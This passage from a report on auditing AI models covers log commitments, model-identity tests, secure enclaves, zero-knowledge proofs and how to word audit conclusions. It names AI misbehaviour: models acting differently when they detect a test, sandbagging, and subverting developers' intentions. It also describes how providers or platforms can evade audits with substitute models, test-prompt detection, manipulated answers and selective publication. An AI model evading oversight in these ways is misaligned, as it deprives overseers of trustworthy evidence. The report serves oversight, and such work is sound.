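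A developer can commit to a log without revealing it. It hashes each reply together with a secret random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. For a million replies, this takes 20 rounds. When the auditor draws a reply, the developer reveals it along with its random number and 20 other hashes, which the auditor uses to recompute the fingerprint. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other replies, and the developer can't replace a faulty reply after seeing that the auditor has drawn it. But if the developer removed faulty replies before committing, the fingerprints will still match, so the auditor also needs to check that the log is complete.

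A developer who controls the random draw can hide faults. Suppose 5% of replies are faulty and the developer's software picks the sample of 59. A random sample of that size contains no faulty replies only 4.8% of the time, but a developer who secretly tried 20 random draws would have a 63% chance of finding such a sample. To prevent this, the auditor can take the random numbers from a public source that neither side controls, and only after the developer has committed to the log. This adds almost no work. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses public randomness in a similar way, to set the order in which a model trains on data that the developer has already committed to.

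### Testing whether customers get the same model

A commitment shows which model the auditor examined, but not which one customers use. An auditor can compare the two by sending both the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how many tokens two replies to the same prompt have in common, position by position. Their test statistic is

average match within the first set + average match within the second set − 2 × average match between the sets.

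If two replies match in 20 positions on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, the result is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If replies from different sets match in only 15 positions, the result is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

With an average of 10 replies to each of about 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than $1. A difference could come from quantisation or a software error, so it doesn't prove dishonesty.

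Such tests are weaker against a provider who tries to evade them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the real model, or who uses a substitute model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Honest providers also use different settings, which can look like a different model. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model on each reply and measures how surprising the reply is compared with what that model usually writes. The method adjusts for settings that shift all the replies together, then counts those that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising. A check takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on one graphics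 chip. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a simulated provider of Qwen3.8-27B used a substitute for 10% of requests, under ordinary settings, the detection rates were:

| Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
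| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute model, so the result can depend heavily on how a provider runs it. This method also requires the claimed model's weights. With a closed model, an auditor can compare the audited copy with the public service using Gao and colleagues' test, as long as both use the same settings. Finding no difference still wouldn't rule out a version that behaves differently only on a rare trigger.

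### Audits inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of one to test a proprietary model against another organisation's secret questions. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the evaluators could not see the weights of the model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite, and Google could not see the prompts. The procedure, as Trask and colleagues describe it, is roughly this:

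1. One side starts an enclave that runs software both sides can inspect.
2. The chip signs a hash of that software. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with one computed from the public source code.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the prompts, both encrypted. Each side can hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only functions that can't send data out.
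4. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The signature, called an attestation, proves which software ran but not that the developer uploaded the weights customers use, so the auditor still needs a commitment and an identity test. Both sides must also trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude, and that the chip has no serious flaw. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators' protection depended on the chip makers' independence from Google.

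Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%. An earlier prototype, in *Attestable Audits* (2025), cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a graphics chip because it had no graphics chip. The 2026 pilot used a machine with a single H100 chip, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needs about a dozen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that secure graphics hardware could not yet spread a job over several chips, but the paper relied on an older source, and Nvidia had planned to add this feature.

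The pilot tested only the model's replies. In principle, an auditor could also submit code that runs a probe or patches activations inside the enclave and releases only the totals. The auditor could then study the model's internals while the weights stayed secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used a public model as a stand-in.

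### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly while keeping its inputs secret. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or take the developer's word. Checking each proof takes about 10 milliseconds.

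Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. To test whether the recommender was suppressing a film, they estimated the film's rank from a random sample. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42 to prove, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. These sample sizes match Hoeffding's formula with a 10% risk of error. An audit that required retraining the recommender cost $8,456. The method reveals the network's design, and it can't show that nobody tampered with the training data.

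*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system for language models takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as the model takes to process the text. That system also proves a simplified version of the arithmetic, which can give different answers from the model customers use. Song's method commits the provider to the real weights and proves only a random selection of steps in each calculation.

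In the standard version, the proof covers 105 random steps from each of three groups. If half the work in a group is bad, the chance that every selected step is good is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider's own data determine the selection, so a dishonest provider could change something and try again. Even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it only a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. If an outside source supplies the random numbers, Song assumes fewer attempts and accepts a risk of about one in a million, so the proof needs only 51 steps per group.

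The weakness is that a provider could skip just under half the work, or substitute just under half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes 691 steps per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Song has also not yet proved that this faster version of the method keeps everything secret. For now, secure hardware is much more practical for large models.

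### When manipulated answers can be caught

Most auditors will have none of these proofs and must judge from the answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a platform knows which answers an auditor would consider plausible from an honest model, it can always choose answers that look both honest and fair. The auditor should therefore use private test data with known correct answers.

A platform can sometimes hide a gap in approval rates between two groups even when the auditor uses private data. Suppose an honest model gets 15% of cases wrong and the auditor accepts up to 20% because the task is hard. In an audit of 1,000 people, half from each group, the platform can change 50 answers without crossing the limit. If it changes them all in one group, that group's approval rate moves by 10 percentage points, enough to hide a gap of that size. With 10,000 people, it can change 500 answers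 and hide the same gap.

Experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities gave similar results. Platforms could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the sample grew to 5,000, the gap they could hide shrank to zero on one easy task, recognising smiles, but they could still hide gaps on the others. Access to activations can help expose substituted answers, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

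A company may instead give the auditor a simpler model that supposedly explains the real one. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an explanation usually makes an unfair model look fairer, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a bank's model approves one group 20 percentage points more often than another. If, in both groups, the simpler model approves 90% of the people the real model approves and 10% of those it rejects, its gap will be 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points.

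That difference doesn't prove dishonesty, but an auditor can check whether the simple model's errors follow the same pattern in both groups. Deliberate manipulation tends to make the patterns differ. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated a company that knew about this check and tried to evade it. The company could not bring the visible gap below 10 points.

### What each side can keep private

The safeguards differ in whose secrets they protect:

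| Safeguard | Developer can keep private | Auditor can keep private | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and public randomness | Replies outside the sample | Analysis of the sample | Whether the log was complete |
| Identity test | Weights and logs | The fact that a test is under way | Rare substitutions |
| Secure hardware | Weights and code | Prompts and code | Whether customers get the same weights |
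| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and data | Little, since the developer runs the calculation | Whether the data was sound |

An auditor with little compute can reasonably insist on the first two, which cost a few dollars at most and reveal almost nothing about the model. Secure hardware is worth the extra preparation when the prompts must stay secret or the auditor needs to examine the internals of a closed model.

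None of these safeguards prevents a model from behaving differently when it detects a test, because the misleading answers would still come from the correct weights. The auditor can reduce that risk by drawing conversations at random from the committed log and running probes on their activations, since the model produced those activations in ordinary use.

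## What may the auditor write in the report?

Suppose an auditor draws 299 replies at random from a developer's committed log and runs a lie probe on their activations, and the probe flags none. This evidence supports a much narrower statement than "the model does not deceive", which the developer would like in the report. Accountants have several standard forms of conclusion.

### Five forms of conclusion

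An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has gathered enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor reports only that nothing they found suggests a problem. For agreed-upon procedures, the auditor carries out checks agreed with the client and reports the results without an opinion. A qualified opinion is favourable apart from a stated exception. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because missing evidence could change the whole conclusion.

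| Form | How it might read after a test with a lie probe |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, less than 1% of the replies in the log are lies." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that 1% or more of the replies are lies." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We ran the probe on 299 random replies. It flagged none." |
| Qualified opinion | "In our opinion, less than 1% are lies, except among replies in Chinese, which we could not test." |
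| Disclaimer | "We could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the model lies." |

Agreed-upon procedures are the best fit for most audits of model internals today. Reasonable assurance about lying would require a low non-sampling risk, and probes often miss kinds of lie they weren't trained on. A 95% confidence level covers only the sampling risk, so it doesn't amount to reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can mislead, because nothing will come to the attention of an auditor whose probe can't detect the problem. Limited assurance becomes defensible when the auditor has a narrow question and has shown, by planting faults of the relevant kind, that the method usually finds them.

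An auditor can give a firmer opinion on a narrower subject, such as how often a particular probe fires or how much disabling ten attention heads changes a measured error rate. But readers may mistake an opinion about a probe for an opinion about the model's honesty.

With agreed-upon procedures, a developer who helps choose the checks can pick easy ones, and a report of clean results will still look reassuring. A regulator or a group of customers could set the checks instead.

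The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits to provide reasonable assurance, as Sekwenz and colleagues explain, and a platform that receives a negative result must take corrective measures and undergo another evaluation. If a law required the same assurance for claims about a model's internals, an honest auditor would often have to issue a disclaimer.

Evaluators of AI companies already write conclusions that resemble a qualified opinion, though no formal standard defines them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

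### Levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and time, and has to trust the company less.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, output probabilities, some documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
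| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

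Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels no earlier than 2027.

Their main concern is what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, a company's public model may be well controlled while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Even a perfect examination of the public model's activations wouldn't reveal this.

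At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative. By selecting at random, they can replace part of that assumption with a known risk of error, at least for replies in a log. An auditor with little compute can therefore improve on AAL-2 in this respect, but can't reach that level through probes alone, because it also requires interviews, documents and checks of how the company makes decisions.

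The assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor can examine a model, and they don't include a detection rate. AAL-3 calls for comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models, but a probe can be unreliable even when the auditor has access to every weight. In the sandbagging test described earlier, auditors who could retrain the models still misjudged most of them. A report should therefore give both the assurance level and the share of planted problems that the auditor's methods found.

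In the example conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors write after a three-week evaluation through an API that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader can't tell how many attempts the auditors made, or how often their method would have found this ability if the system had it.

### From an overclaim to a defensible paragraph

In the example of the 299 replies, the overclaim would be:

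> We tested 299 replies and found no deception. The model does not deceive.

With some invented details filled in, a defensible version might read:

> We examined version 4.1 of the model, whose weights have the fingerprint 7f3a… The population is the 2.4 million replies to customers in the developer's log for November 2026. After the developer had committed to the log, we drew 299 replies using public random numbers. The developer supplied these replies' activations from one layer, and we could not recompute them. We ran a lie probe on the activations with a threshold we had fixed in advance, and it flagged none of the replies. We therefore have 95% confidence that the probe would flag less than 1% of the replies in the log, which is the tolerable rate we had set beforehand. In separate tests, the probe caught 120 of 200 lies we had instructed the model to tell, but only 10 of 100 false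 denials of knowledge. It flagged 2 of 2,000 honest replies. We give no opinion on whether the model deceives people, or on replies missing from the log.

Each item prevents a particular mistake:

| Item | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Population | Applying the result to the company's internal use, or to another month |
| Random draw after the commitment | Suspicion that either side picked convenient replies |
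| Model version | Citing the result in support of a later model |
| Access | Assuming that the auditor verified the activations |
| Method and fixed threshold | Adjusting the probe until it stops flagging replies |
| Tolerable rate | Reading "none found" as "none exist" |
| Confidence level | Treating the limit as certain |
| Detector errors | Treating every unflagged reply as honest |

The auditor has to fix the tolerable rate and the confidence level together, before the test. The same 299 replies would support a limit of 1.5% at 99% confidence, or 0.5% at 78% confidence, so an auditor who chose between these afterwards could make the result sound either more certain or stricter.

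Naming the method matters even when two methods give similar totals, because a reader who knows only the total can't tell which behaviour was counted. When Fogliato and colleagues had two AI judges assess the same 120 transcripts for deception, the judges' overall scores differed by only two percentage points. But of the 36 transcripts that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10.

The detector's errors make the largest difference. If π is the share of replies that are lies and *s* is the share of lies the probe catches, the probe must flag at least *s* × π of all replies. So

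π ≤ flagged share / s.

The tests on instructed lies show with 95% confidence that *s* is at least 54%. If the lies in the log are of that kind, they make up at most 1%/0.54, or about 1.8%, of replies. For false denials, the tests show only that *s* is at least 5.5%, so lies of that kind could make up as much as 18% of replies. Both limits combine two estimates that each have a 5% risk of error, so each limit holds with at least 90% confidence. If the log contains a third kind of lie that the probe never catches, the test sets no limit on the share of replies that are lies.

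The false-alarm rate can help the auditor spot a faulty probe, even though the probe raised no alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of honest replies, there is about a three-quarters chance that it will flag none in a batch of 299. If the rate were 1%, the chance of no flags would be only 5%, and the auditor should suspect a fault such as the wrong layer or threshold. Mixing a few known lies into the batch would show whether the probe was working.

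The wording also has to change if the developer withholds something. Suppose the auditor receives only 289 of the 299 replies and none is flagged. The auditor follows financial auditing's rule for missing paperwork and counts the other ten as faults, which raises the limit from 1% to about 5.6%. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

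### What the rest of the report should contain

The paragraph describes the test but not the people who carried it out. In Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, the proposed remedy is a standard format for the context of an evaluation, which can be a separate document or part of an existing report. It has six items:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
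- what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
- how they carried out the evaluation
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the auditors were selected and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

For all six, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, by how fully they covered each item. A score of 0 means no information, 1 means a minimal account and 2 means a comprehensive one. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Thirteen reports gave no information on access, and 17 gave none on selection or payment. Many were developers' reports on their own models, so some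 of the gaps are unsurprising. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a report on a poor evaluation could score highly if it described the flaws in full.

The item on what would make a result out of date is especially important for AI. A correct statement about November's log will remain true, but it may soon be a poor guide to the model that customers are using. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or be reviewed when those conditions change. They would also have the report include the auditor's reasoning, any reservations and recommendations for fixing problems. The company's board would get the full report, and the public could get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

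### Who should audit, and who decides what to publish

An auditor inside the company can examine evidence that outsiders never see, but may depend on the company for money, access and permission to publish. An independent outside body can publish more freely but may have little evidence to examine.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate models from inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They could follow models through training, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*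 (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, although it would prefer pooled or government funding.

That funding would rule out AAL-3, for which Brundage and colleagues require payment from a source other than the audited company. They also mention that other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. One client is unlikely to supply that share at a firm of Accenture's size, but it easily could at a small specialist evaluator, which may have more of the necessary expertise.

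In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR and stated that METR would publish its results. It is less clear how freely such evaluators can publish. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

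The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the details a rival would want are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

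OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

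One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A random sample of internal runs can't establish this.

Goodfire's work comes closest to an audit of model internals, since its researchers will analyse those internals to monitor and debug training. However, OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers and that Goodfire will publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders can't rely on it as they would on an independent opinion.

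The White House accord gives companies until 31 December to hire an auditor, but it settles none of this. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord fails to define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from such rules, but the gap she describes is real. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could benefit from wider auditing.

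Selective publication could make even a carefully worded report misleading. Suppose 1% of a model's replies would trigger the probe, and the developer hires five auditors who each test 299 random replies. There is about a 23% chance that at least one auditor finds no reply that triggers the probe, and the developer could publish only that auditor's report. A public register that lists each audit before it begins would show readers that there were four others.

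Before either knows the results, the auditor and developer should also agree on what the auditor may publish. The sample size, number of flags, tolerable rate, confidence level and detector error rates would rarely help a rival build a better model. A contract can guarantee the auditor's right to publish these figures and to describe anything the developer removes, even if details such as the probe's layer stay secret.
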